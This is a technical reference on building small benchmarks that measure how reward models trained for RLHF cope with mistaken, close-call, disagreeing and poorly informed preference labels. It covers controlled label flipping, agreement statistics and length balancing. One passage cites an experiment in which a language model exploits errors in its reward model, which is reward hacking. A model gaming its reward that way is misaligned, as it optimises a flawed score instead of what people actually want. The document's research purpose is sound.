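# Designing small benchmarks for how reward models cope with noisy and conflicting preference labels

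## What reward models learn from, and what robustness to bad labels means

A reward model is a neural network, usually a converted language model, that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, the reward, which should be higher for responses people would like better. Developers use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a chatbot's language model to give responses that earn higher rewards. The reward model learns what people like only from their past choices between responses, and some of those choices are mistaken, arbitrary or contested. A benchmark for robustness to bad labels measures how much such choices distort the model's rewards.

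Each choice is recorded as a preference pair: a prompt, two responses, and a label showing which response somebody preferred. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reprints a pair from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. The user asks for a singer's home address. One response refuses on legal and ethical grounds, the other offers an address, and the label marks the refusal as preferred.

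### From choices to scores

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, described reward model training in roughly its present form. They paid labellers to pick the better of two summaries of a Reddit post, and collected about 65,000 of these comparisons. They then took a language model that could already write summaries, added a final layer that outputs a single number, and trained it to give the preferred summary the higher number.

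The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that the probability of somebody preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

The function σ, the logistic function, turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give 0.5. Adding ten points to both rewards changes nothing, so a reward on its own has no meaning, and only the gap does. The gap between the better response and the worse one is the margin. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average over all pairs of

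loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose that halfway through training, the model gives the refusal in the example a reward of 1.2 and the address a reward of 0.4. The margin is 0.8, so the model's probability for the refusal is σ(0.8) = 0.69 and the loss is −ln 0.69 = 0.37. If the labeller had clicked on the wrong response, the loss would be −ln 0.31 = 1.17, and training would push the margin down instead of up. The strength of the push equals one minus the probability that the model currently gives to the labelled response, so it is 0.31 for the correct label and 0.69 for the wrong one. The wrong label pushes more than twice as hard here because the model already ranks the pair correctly.

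If one label in five is wrong on pairs of this kind, the pulls from correct and wrong labels balance where the probability is 0.8, at a margin of ln 4, or about 1.39. If no labels are wrong, there is no such balance, and the margin can keep growing throughout training. In both cases, the refusal scores higher than the address. Damage from bad labels is easy to miss mainly because errors shrink the margin long before they reverse the ranking.

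A trained reward model then has two main uses. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes a response y to a prompt x, receives a score, and shifts towards responses that score well. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here π and π₀ are the probabilities that the current and the original language model give to the response, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. The penalty keeps the language model's output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. A simpler way to use a reward model is best-of-N selection, which generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. Both procedures favor responses with unusually high scores, including scores that are high by mistake. Developers also use reward models to filter training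 data (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025, *RewardBench 2*).

Some recent training instead uses rewards that a program can check, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is correct. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) accept that human preference data may matter less as this kind of training spreads, but say it remains central to areas such as safety training, personalization and evaluation.

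### Four faults in a label

A slip is a label that contradicts what the labeller meant, caused for example by a misread answer, a click on the wrong side or a bug in the software that stores the choice. People are poor at catching slips afterwards. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose between AI responses and then, on four trials each, showed them the response they had rejected under a heading that said they had chosen it. They missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and some wrote out reasons for liking the response they had rejected. Because Wu planted the swaps, this figure doesn't show how often slips occur. But a single bug can cause many of them. Wu also describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, where correcting the ratings changed the winner in nearly half of the examples.

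A close call is a pair whose responses are equally good, or nearly so. In another pair from Wang and colleagues, a user wants help with a running routine, and both responses simply ask what sort of running or programme the user has in mind. The labeller still has to pick one. In extreme cases, the labeller may have no preference at all. Ghafouri and colleagues found a person who had scored the same stock reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100.

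Labellers also disagree because they want different things. In one example from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and one response runs to 356 words and the other to 53. A labeller who likes thoroughness and a labeller who likes brevity can both be right about what they want. *Diverging Preferences* examined the individual votes behind two public datasets. Labellers took opposite sides on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, even after the researchers had set aside pairs on which everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. The researchers attributed most of these splits to taste and to prompts open to several readings, and only a minority to error.

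The last fault is partial observation, in which a labeller judges without all the facts. One of Wu's participants praised a response as "specific and accurate" when it described Lucifer as a planet and the brightest thing in the night sky after the moon and the sun. The response was wrong, but it reads well to anyone who lacks the background and does not look it up. A labeller who reads a program without running it can make the same kind of mistake.

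The four faults behave differently when somebody collects more labels, and for that reason a benchmark has to inject them separately.

| Fault | The same person judges again | Many people judge |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | Usually corrects it | The majority picks the right response |
| Close call | Picks either response, almost at random | The votes split near half and half |
| Real difference | Picks the same response | The votes split in a stable ratio, which can be anything |
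| Missing facts | Picks the same response | A majority, perhaps a large one, picks the wrong response |

Many datasets have only one label per pair, which is not enough to tell which fault produced it. Where people have labeled the same item more than once, outright mistakes seem to cause a minority of the inconsistencies. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases from PRISM, a dataset of rated conversations, in which the same person had given identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. They attributed 25 cases to the absence of any preference, 14 to a preference formed on the spot, four to confusion about the task, and one to a real but unsettled attitude. The sample is small, and the classification depends on the researchers' reading of each case.

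### How often labellers agree

Reported agreement between labellers has changed little in six years. Stiennon and colleagues reported 72% in 2020. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reported 72.6% for the labellers who produced its training data and 77.3% for a separate group. For HH-RLHF, also from 2022, Wang and colleagues cite about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers. *RMB* (2024), a reward model benchmark, reported 70% on helpfulness and 86% on harmlessness. Human annotators in *TaP* (2025) reached nearly 80% on 300 samples, and a double-blind recheck of 5% of the pairs in *LegalRewardBench* (2026) also found about 80%. At the low end, Wu's participants matched the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

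A simple model converts these agreement rates into error rates. If two labellers aim at the same right answer and each misses it independently with probability e, they agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². Agreement of 80% then implies an error rate of about 11%, 72% implies about 17%, and 63% implies roughly a quarter. These estimates are a fair guide to how much error it is realistic to inject, but no more than that, because the formula counts every disagreement as an error and misses errors that labellers share, such as those they make because they all lack the same fact.

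Agreement rates also depend on how researchers count agreement and what they ask annotators to do. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two human judges of research ideas gave the same verdict 44% of the time but avoided contradicting each other 90% of the time; the difference comes from cases where only one of them called a tie. In *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), the annotators' rate of non-disagreement on comparisons rose from 0.63 to 0.75 after the team rewrote the instructions, so part of the original disagreement was about the task. Stiennon and colleagues report that agreement among researchers ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to 80% on the easiest, and reached about 95% on comparisons they had discussed. The higher rate after discussion suggests that one researcher had often missed something a colleague could point out, although people also tend to conform when they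 talk.

Some of the disagreement comes from people contradicting their own earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of responses twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier answers. They picked the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, the overall rate could easily be off by ten points, but the lower rate for slight preferences is what we would expect if those choices were close.

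### Three tests that share one name

Researchers use "robustness" for three quite different tests of a reward model.

One is to train on faulty labels and test on clean ones. *CleanRM* (2026) formally defines the aim as making as few errors as possible on the true labels after training on noisy ones. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024), Shen, Sharma and Qin reversed labels at random in four public datasets and reported that accuracy barely suffered until 30 to 40% of them were wrong, though at 30% their models kept anywhere from 79% to 95% of their best accuracy. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports similar tolerance in a newer model, which still scored 0.757 on RewardBench (chance is 0.5) after half of its training labels had become arbitrary. Wu's experiments are less reassuring, because in the smaller of two reward models the average margin had already halved when 16% of the labels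 were wrong, even though accuracy stayed above 61% up to 30%.

Another test takes a finished model and scores it on pairs that people disagree about. Neither response is the right one, so a good model's probability should match the split among people, at about 0.6 for A if six in ten prefer A. Zhang and colleagues found that the probabilities from Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a leading reward model of the time, did not match the split. The model gave its favoured response an average probability of 0.84 on pairs where labellers agreed, and still 0.76 on pairs that most of them had called a tie. Researchers now have more data for such tests. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four public datasets with several annotators per pair and turns the votes into soft labels, which record the share of people who preferred each response.

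These two tests need separate answer keys, because the same change in a model can look bad on one and good on the other. Shen and colleagues found that reversed labels pushed a model's probabilities towards 0.5 on all pairs. This shift loses signal on clean pairs, but on contested pairs it could make the model look as if it had learned where people disagree.

The remaining test rewords the inputs, for instance by adding typos, and checks whether the scores change. Because it changes the text, not the labels, it serves only as a check in a benchmark of bad labels. If harmless rewording changes the scores as much as an injected fault does, the fault's apparent effect may be due to phrasing.

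One cannot answer either of the label questions from a standard leaderboard. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, most with one correct response and three wrong ones, and Malik and colleagues verified the answers by several methods before scoring more than 100 models. Measuring the effect of bad labels requires two models that differ only in their labels. Leaderboard entries also differ in size, base model and training data, and a high score may come from clean labels or from a training method that coped with bad ones. A moderate labelling fault would also be hard to notice. In Wu's experiments, reversing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, less than the gap between many neighbouring entries.

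Builders of clean test sets try to exclude contested pairs. Malik and colleagues made their safety questions deliberately conservative where users might disagree about what a model should do. Their "Ties" section comes closest to including contested pairs, with 102 prompts such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow, but nobody disputes that red and green are equally correct answers. A model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family led their 2025 table with 84.1 out of 100. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested models from that family on predicting which of two responses a particular user had strongly preferred, given the user's own background notes, and they were right 58.8% of the time on average. The two scores are not directly comparable, because the tasks differ and guessing scores 25 on most of the first and 50 on the second. But a developer who had chosen a model by the leaderboard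 would have had no warning of the low accuracy on individual users' preferences.

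## Choosing the claim to test and building pairs with a known answer

The claim a benchmark is meant to test determines most of its design. To test whether method X loses less performance than method Y when 20% of the labels are wrong, the builder varies only the training method and the labels. The base model, the prompts and responses, their order in training, the amount of training and the test pairs all stay the same. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) used this design in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* to compare ways of training a language model directly on preference pairs. They took 19,852 pairs from UltraFeedback, reversed 0, 10, 20 or 30% of the labels, and gave every method the same pairs in the same order, with three random seeds per error rate.

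Testing whether one method "loses" less than another requires running each on error-free labels, because the loss is measured from that run. But loss alone can be misleading. In a separate simulation, Luo and colleagues measured how far each method's estimate of people's preferences lay from the truth. When the share of reversed labels rose from zero to 20%, the error of an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit rose from 0.162 to 0.563, while the error of a method that discards the worst-fitting pairs fell from 0.722 to 0.304. Judged only by loss, the discarding method does better, although its error on error-free labels was more than four times as large. A usable claim therefore gives each method's score on error-free labels next to its loss.

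The claim also determines which labels a method may use for tuning. Luo and colleagues tuned every method in the simulation on clean labels. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, corrupted both the training and tuning labels and left only the test labels unchanged. Their setup is closer to that of a developer who has bought one batch of labels and doesn't know which are wrong.

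### Four sources of a known answer

Identifying a wrong label requires knowing the right one, and every method of determining the right one has some error. If a share k of the test answers is wrong, and the mistakes are unrelated to the models under test, the measured accuracy gap between two models is the true gap multiplied by 1 − 2k. A true gap of 10 points is measured as 9 points when 5% of the answers are wrong, and as 5 points when 25% are. Mistakes that happen to match one model's tendencies are worse, because they can make the less accurate model score higher.

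The builder can avoid the problem by settling the answer before producing the texts. They choose a few attributes of a response, decide what each is worth, and then produce texts that have or lack them. These values define which response is better and by how much. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) used the same idea in *B-Pref* for simulated robots, whose tasks come with a reward function. Pairs made this way are easy to produce, and most of the work is checking that each text has its intended attributes. Their main weakness is realism, because readers also respond to things the chosen attributes leave out, and planted mistakes may not look like natural ones. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) avoided synthetic pairs for this reason in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*.

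Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), instead takes its answers from two other sources. One is a set of five existing tests with automatic checkers, covering general knowledge, mathematics, science, code and following instructions. Four language models each wrote 32 responses to each of up to 500 prompts per test, and the checkers marked every response right or wrong. The team then dropped prompts on which a model got fewer than 10% or more than 90% of its responses right, with exceptions for tests that have few valid options. A very high rate means the prompt is too easy, and at a very low rate the few right answers may be lucky guesses with nonsensical reasoning. From the remaining prompts, the team sampled up to 128 per model for each test, 2,555 in all. To measure pairwise accuracy, they drew five pairs from each prompt's 32 responses, matching a right answer with a wrong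 one.

Pairs with checkable answers need no labellers, and their wrong responses contain mistakes that models really make. But a checker can reject a correct answer in an unexpected form. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites proofs and the many equivalent ways of writing a mathematical result as examples of why checking rules are hard to write. A checker also marks answers only as right or wrong, so its verdict doesn't show whether 55% or 95% of people would prefer the right one. Frick and colleagues note that correctness and human preference don't always align.

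The other part of PPE consists of 16,038 votes by 6,120 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. The team sampled the comparisons so that 20 models appeared about equally often. Random voting mistakes pull the scores of all reward models towards 50%, but with this many votes a real difference between two reward models can still show up. The votes can't establish which response in a particular pair is better, because each pair has only one vote.

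A builder who wants that answer from people needs more votes per pair the closer the pair is. If 95% of people prefer one response, the majority of three voters picks it 99% of the time. If 55% prefer it, it takes about 270 voters for the majority to pick it 95% of the time. Sixty such pairs would take about 16,000 votes, as many as PPE's whole collection. Keeping only the pairs on which a handful of voters agree takes far fewer votes, but it removes most of the close calls and doesn't correct for facts that none of the voters know.

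Many researchers avoid this expense by treating the labels of an existing dataset as correct. Pan and colleagues first screened five datasets with Cleanlab, a program that flags labels a classifier rates as improbable. It flagged 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% of HelpSteer, 6.1% of UltraFeedback, 39% of HH-RLHF and 48% of SHP, and the team used the three with the lowest rates as ground truth. This kind of screening can miss systematic errors, such as the scoring bug in UltraFeedback, because it looks for labels that don't fit the overall pattern.

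Errors already in the training labels also weaken the effect of any noise the builder adds. If a quarter of the labels are already wrong, roughly what the agreement rate for HH-RLHF implies, reversing a random 20% of all labels corrects some of those errors, so the total error rate rises by only 10 points, to 35%. This may be part of the reason why reversed labels lowered accuracy so little in Wu's experiments, which used HH-RLHF.

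A stronger model can also supply the answers. *RMB* had GPT-4 list five key features of a good response to each prompt and then rate every response on a five-point scale. It left out pairs whose ratings were 2.5 points or more apart and balanced the remaining gaps. The gaps gave a rough measure of how close two responses were, but getting them required running GPT-4. On a sample of 200 pairs, GPT-4 agreed with human annotators 75.4% of the time on helpfulness and 78.0% on harmlessness.

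Researchers can use one reward model to check another in the same way. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) reproduces an experiment by Gao and colleagues, who scored a language model's responses with both the reward model that had trained it and a held-out reference model. The growing gap between the two scores showed how far the language model was exploiting errors in its reward model. If the reference model also labels the training pairs, its labels are exact by definition, as they would be with a written formula, but nobody can read the rule that produced them. A model under test can also gain points for sharing the reference model's biases, such as a preference for long answers.

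### The running example

The example in the rest of this reference uses a written-down utility because we need to know how close each pair is, what each of two groups wants, and which facts a labeller missed. The other sources give at most two of these.

Each prompt is a request for help choosing between products, such as phone plans. A response earns 8 points if its facts about the products are correct, 4 if its recommendation fits the user's budget, 2 if it explains the choice and 1 if it names an alternative. Each point adds 0.2 to the response's utility, and the Bradley-Terry formula converts the difference in utility between two responses into the probability that a fully informed person prefers the better one. The builder chose these weights, which are not meant to represent what real customers value.

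| Lead in points | Difference in utility | Probability of preferring the better response | Test pairs | Training pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 60 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 60 | 1,000 |
| 7 | 1.4 | 0.80 | 60 | 1,000 |
| 15 | 3.0 | 0.95 | 60 | 1,000 |

One response can lead another by one point when it has only its facts right (8 points) and the other does everything except get the facts right (7 points), or when the two differ only in whether they name an alternative. The builder mixes such pairs so that a reward model can't get all the close ones right by learning a single attribute. The widest lead, 15 points, allows no such mixing because it occurs only when one response has every attribute and the other has none.

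The 240 test pairs come from 240 different prompts, so an error in interpreting one prompt affects only one pair. The 4,000 training pairs share no prompts with the test core, and the builder should also remove any training prompts that are reworded copies of test prompts. Together the two sets need 8,480 responses. A language model can write them from lists of attributes, and people can then read all 480 test responses and a sample of the training responses.

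Both sets have the same mix of closeness, and they should also have the same mix of topics. *Beyond Binary Preferences* tested reward models trained on corrupted labels, and their scores on RewardBench's safety questions stayed between 0.743 and 0.895 in every condition except fully random labels. A test core with extra safety questions would therefore make any reward model look less affected by corrupted labels.

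There are five versions of the training labels:

- Error-free labels always name the better response as the winner. They produce the baseline model.
- Uniform flips reverse the labels of 800 pairs drawn at random.
- Flips among close pairs also reverse 800 labels, concentrated on the pairs with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.65.
- Two groups who disagree label the pool together. The second group has different tastes, and its choices depart from the error-free labels on 800 pairs.
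- Hidden facts leave the labellers unable to tell whether a response's claims are true. On 800 pairs they choose the one that only looks better.

The error-free baseline in this example always picks the better option, as B-Pref's perfect teacher does. Luo and colleagues instead drew the clean labels in their simulation from the Bradley-Terry model, so some of them favoured the worse response. Drawing labels that way here would give 26% of the training pairs a label for the worse response before any faults were injected.

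This choice has two side effects. The error-free labels show which response is better but not by how much, so they don't train the baseline model to recognize close pairs. Label repair also becomes easier than it would be on real data. Luo and colleagues proved a limit on what one label can reveal when clean labels are random draws. If a label is equally likely to be reversed or not, and the preference probability is 0.55, even a judge who knows everyone's true preferences will be wrong 45% of the time about whether it was reversed. This is because a reversed label looks the same as a genuine preference for the worse response. The error-free labels here never favor the worse response, so the limit doesn't apply. Claims about label repair therefore need an additional run in which the clean labels are random draws too.

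### Equal amounts, one fault at a time

All four injected conditions change 800 labels, though not the same 800, since the faults affect different pairs. Because the counts are equal, a difference in damage reflects the kind of fault. Luo and colleagues' simulation shows how large that difference can be. They treated a preference as a direction, meaning a set of weights on response features, and measured the angle between the true and estimated directions. Averaged over error rates from 10 to 40%, the ordinary fit was off by 22 degrees when reversals were random and by 34 degrees when they were concentrated on pairs with a feature unrelated to quality. The concentrated reversals did this extra damage only when the features had a skewed distribution, not when they followed a bell curve.

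The same simulation included reversals on clear-cut pairs, but only at rates of 5% and 10% and with stronger underlying preferences, so its results don't show whether these reversals do more harm than random ones. Wu avoided this problem by using a 30% rate for both targeted and random reversals.

The builder has to count the labels that changed. If a program replaces 20% of the labels with coin flips, half of the flips match the original label, so only 10% of the labels change. Papers don't always specify whether their "noise rate" counts replaced or changed labels. The builder can count the changes directly by comparing the noisy labels with the error-free version.

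Twenty per cent is a realistic error rate. It falls within the range implied by how often labellers agree, and Pan and colleagues use it as the main setting in their experiments.

It is better to keep the number of flips equal and report the utility reversed beside the results, since equal counts don't mean equal harm. The average uniform flip reverses a difference in utility of 1.3, while the average flip among close pairs reverses one of about 0.4. Matching the total utility reversed would take more than three times as many flips among the close pairs, about 2,600, and there are only 2,000 such pairs. Counting labels is also closer to practice, because developers can estimate an error rate from repeated labelling and some training methods take one as a setting. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) likewise tested both uniform flips and flips that became more likely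 as the alternatives came closer, for labels that record which of two preferences is stronger.

If a model trained on a mixture of faults does badly, the builder can't tell which fault was responsible, and a training method that copes with slips may do nothing about hidden facts. Lee and colleagues therefore changed one fault at a time and left combinations for later. There is still an argument for mixing faults, since real datasets contain several at once.

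Combinations of faults are worth testing only after the single-fault results are in, and only to check a specific suspicion. For example, a method that discards labels it fits badly may handle random flips well, but when a minority group has also labelled part of the pool, it could discard that group's labels along with the mistakes. The combined condition should still change 800 labels, 400 from each fault. Applying both faults independently at full strength would leave 32% of the labels wrong, and the extra damage might come only from the larger number of wrong labels. At half strength each, if the faults act separately and damage grows in proportion to the number of labels changed, the combined loss should be the average of the two single-fault losses. A clearly larger loss means that the faults make each other worse.

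### Balancing length and format

Wu found that the correlation between a response's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 when half of the labels had been swapped. With no usable signal left, the model ranked responses partly by length. If the better response is the longer one in 70% of the test pairs, a model that has learned only to prefer longer responses would score 70%. Its score would barely change as the labels got worse, so it would look very robust on the benchmark.

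In natural data, correct responses can tend to be either longer or shorter than incorrect ones. Frick and colleagues included a scorer that rewards only length, and it got 46% of PPE's correctness pairs right overall and 31% of the code pairs. Always choosing the shorter program would therefore have been right about 69% of the time. In the team's 2024 results, only one of 15 reward models and language-model judges did better on code.

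In the running example, the better response is longer in 30 of the 60 test pairs at each level of closeness and shorter in the other 30. It has more headings and bullet points in half of each group, which gives 15 pairs for every combination of length and format. The training pool follows the same plan, with 250 pairs per combination. The differences also have to be the same size in both directions. If the better response is 200 words longer in half of the pairs and 10 words shorter in the other half, the reward model can still lower its training loss by preferring longer responses.

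The builder should also check the balance among the 800 changed labels. If most of them fall on pairs whose better response is short, they train the model to prefer longer responses, and the result reflects both label noise and a length bias. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) deliberately made the chance of a flip depend on features of the pair, including one based on length. Flips that depend on length are reasonable to study, but they need a separate condition.

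RM-Bench, a test of 1,327 prompts, controls style more tightly. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes three better and three worse responses per prompt, which let a builder compare the same content across different lengths and formats. *RightDiff* (2026) adds that the errors are planted and that some responses are restyled to look more polished than their content deserves. Pairing each better response with each worse one gives nine comparisons per prompt, but a model that misses the planted error will probably get several of the nine wrong. Doing the same with the 240 test prompts would produce 2,160 comparisons, but they would carry much less information than comparisons from 2,160 separate prompts.

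## Adding wrong and inconsistent labels

Lee and colleagues built B-Pref in 2021 because testing every new learning algorithm on real people was too slow. The usual substitute, a simulated person who always picks the better option, was unrealistic. They wrote a program that labels pairs as a fallible teacher might, with a separate setting for each kind of lapse. The same approach works for chatbot answers if the benchmark's builder knows how many wrong labels each setting produces.

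### A simulated teacher with five settings

The program receives two short clips of a simulated robot's movements, along with the reward the robot earned at each time step. It produces a label in four steps.

1. If neither clip's total reward reaches a skip threshold, the program discards the pair, like a person who sees nothing worth rewarding in either clip.
2. If the two totals differ by less than a tie threshold, the label records a tie, written as half a vote for each clip.
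3. Otherwise, the program draws a winner with probability P(A preferred to B) = σ(β[G(A) − G(B)]). Here G(A) is clip A's total reward, with the reward at each step multiplied by γ once for every step that remains in the clip.
4. With probability ε, the program makes a mistake and reverses the winner.

The rationality constant β sets how reliably the teacher chooses the better clip in the third step. At β = 0 the teacher chooses either clip with equal probability, and as β approaches infinity it always chooses the better one. Setting γ below 1 gives less weight to earlier steps in a clip. At γ = 0.9, the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry about 65% of the weight.

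The perfect teacher has an infinite β, a full memory (γ = 1), no mistakes (ε = 0) and both thresholds at zero. Each of the five other teachers changes one setting: β = 1, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1, or an active threshold for skips or ties. An active threshold equals 10% of the robot's current average reward over the length of a clip, so it rises as the robot improves. The paper's appendix lists ε = 0 for the teacher that makes mistakes, which would make it identical to the perfect one, so anyone repeating the experiment should use the 0.1 from the main text.

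Lee and colleagues tested the teachers on four tasks: making a two-legged robot walk, making a four-legged robot walk, and having a robot arm press a button or sweep an object into place. Two algorithms, PEBBLE and PrefPPO, learned a reward function from the labels and trained the robot on it. The researchers ran each setting ten times and averaged the middle half of the runs. They scored walking relative to a robot trained on the true reward, and the arm tasks by success rate.

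Both algorithms did fairly well with the perfect teacher and with the teachers that skipped pairs or declared ties. They often did badly with the β = 1 teacher and the one that made mistakes. The discussion of the results leaves out the short-memory teacher, although that teacher can also pick the worse clip. Softening the labels, so that the preferred clip got 0.95 instead of 1, barely helped the walking robot when the teacher made mistakes.

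On the four-legged robot, ties and skipped pairs were even more useful than perfect labels. One possible reason is that a perfect teacher must pick a winner even when the difference is negligible, and that label looks as certain as any other. Error-free labels are therefore a reference point rather than an upper limit on performance, so a condition with faulty labels can beat the baseline without there being a bug.

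The results don't show whether mistakes do more harm than unreliable choices between close options. Setting ε to 0.1 makes 10% of the labels wrong on every task, but the number wrong at β = 1 depends on the size of the rewards, which differs between tasks and changes as the robot learns. The running example avoids this problem by fixing the number of changed labels at 800.

### What uniform flips do to a preference

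A uniform flip reverses every label with the same probability e, whatever the pair. Suppose people prefer response A to response B with probability p. After the flips, a label for A can arise in two ways. Either the labeller chose A and the label survived, or the labeller chose B and the fault reversed it. The probability of a label for A is therefore

p′ = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

Subtracting one half from both sides gives p′ − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½). Uniform flips therefore shrink every preference's distance from an even split to 1 − 2e times its original size.

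With p = 0.9 and e = 0.3, the new probability is 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.66. In the Bradley-Terry model, the margin that would match these labels exactly is the log-odds, ln[p / (1 − p)], which fall from 2.20 to 0.66. The new probability and the new log-odds are both 0.66 by coincidence.

When e is exactly one half, the factor 1 − 2e is zero and every label is equally likely to favor either response. When e is below one half, the factor is positive, so the response most people prefer still gets most of the labels, and pairs with more lopsided preferences still have more lopsided labels. With enough data, a reward model can therefore learn the right order even when 30% or 40% of labels are flipped uniformly at random. This helps explain why margins in Wu's experiments on HH-RLHF fell well before accuracy did.

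"Enough data" can mean a lot of data, though. For close pairs, the number of labels needed to find the majority is proportional to 1 / (1 − 2e)², where e is the flip rate. That is about 2.8 times as many labels at a flip rate of 20% as with no flips, and 6.3 times as many at 30%. A pool of 4,000 pairs should therefore show damage at flip rates that a much larger pool would tolerate.

For the running example's error-free labels, p is always 1, and 20% uniform flips lower it to 0.8 at every level of closeness. The effect is more varied in the additional run for claims about label repair, where the clean labels are random draws:

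| Lead in points | Probability before flips | Probability after 20% flips | Log-odds before | Log-odds after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| 7 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 1.40 | 0.76 |
| 15 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 3.00 | 1.22 |

The closest pairs keep 60% of their log-odds but the clearest keep only 41%, so the flipped labels no longer fit the Bradley-Terry model. For example, a response with all four attributes scores 15 points, one with only its facts right scores 8, and one that only names an alternative scores 1. Each leads the next by 1.4 in utility, and the first leads the last by 2.8. After the flips, the log-odds are 0.76 for each step, so the model requires 1.52 between the first and last responses, but the actual figure is 1.18. No set of rewards can match all three log-odds, so training produces a compromise between them.

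### Flips that depend on the pair or the labeller

The builder should fix the number of flips in advance. If a program reverses each of the 4,000 labels with probability 0.2, the total will usually fall between 750 and 850. The four levels of closeness and the four combinations of length and format divide the pool into 16 groups of 250 pairs. Reversing 50 randomly chosen labels in each group gives exactly 800 uniform flips, balanced across closeness, length and format.

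**Closeness.** People make more errors when two answers are nearly equal. The close-pair condition reverses 100 labels in each of the eight groups with leads of one or three points, or 40% of the labels at those two levels. It reverses no labels elsewhere. This rate would be too high if the clean labels were random draws, because it would lower p from 0.55 to 0.51, and a model could learn almost nothing from 1,000 such pairs.

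B-Pref's rationality constant, β, is a smoother alternative. In the running example, β = 1.6 gives about 800 wrong labels, with error rates of roughly 42%, 28%, 10% and 1% at the four levels. This is more realistic than a sudden jump from 40% to zero, but it contrasts less with the uniform flips. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* controls its flips in nearly the same way, dividing the gap between the options by a temperature.

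A builder who draws labels from the Bradley-Terry model has to count the errors afterwards. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) scored pairs of responses with a large reward model and drew labels from the Bradley-Terry model. Of the 300,000 labels, 33.6% favored the lower-scored response. Rescaling the scores would have changed this percentage.

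**Carelessness.** Suppose ten simulated labellers each label 400 pairs. Six of them get 10% of their labels wrong and four get 35% wrong, which gives 240 + 560 = 800 flips. If the builder assigns pairs to labellers at random and leaves their names out of the training data, this condition only repeats the uniform one, because the data then contains no clue to who gave each label. The condition tests something new if the training method can use the names to estimate each labeller's reliability, or if each labeller handles a separate topic. For example, the four careless labellers might label all the phone plans, which would concentrate errors in that part of the data.

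Some careless labellers favour whichever answer appears on the left. Such a labeller might get 10% of the labels wrong when the better answer is on the left and 30% when it is on the right. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that, for a model that learns only from the difference between two rewards, errors with two such rates are equivalent to errors with a single rate. If the better answer appears on each side equally often, this labeller's errors are equivalent to flipping 20% of labels uniformly at random, so the benchmark doesn't need a separate condition for them.

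Length can cause labelling errors in two ways, which affect a reward model differently. Labellers may make more mistakes of every kind on long answers because they are tiring to read, or they may prefer whichever answer is longer. *When Human Preferences Flip* models the first kind of error, using a logistic function of several features to calculate each pair's flip probability. These features include the average length of the two responses and the absolute difference between their lengths. Both length features stay the same if the responses are swapped, so they cannot represent a labeller who prefers the longer answer.

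To add a preference for longer responses, the builder reverses labels only where the better response is shorter. In the running example, reversing 40% of the 2,000 such pairs gives 800 flips. The longer response then wins 2,800 of the 4,000 labels, or 70%, compared with 50% under uniform flips, which trains the reward model to prefer length. If tired labellers instead get 30% wrong on the longer half of the pairs and 10% wrong on the shorter half, that also makes 800 flips, but the longer response still wins about half of the labels, so the reward model does not learn to prefer length.

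### When most labels in a group are wrong

A builder might combine the last two patterns by reversing labels on close pairs whose better response is shorter. The pool has only 1,000 of these pairs, so 800 flips would make 80% of their labels wrong, while the overall flip rate would still be 20%.

By the formula for uniform flips, a local flip rate of 0.8 turns a probability of 1 into 0.2, so about 80% of the labels favor the worse response. A model that learns them well ranks these pairs backwards, and more data of the same kind only makes it more confident. The labels look exactly like those of people who sincerely prefer the longer answer. This is a bias rather than noise, so it belongs under the conditions for differing tastes and hidden facts.

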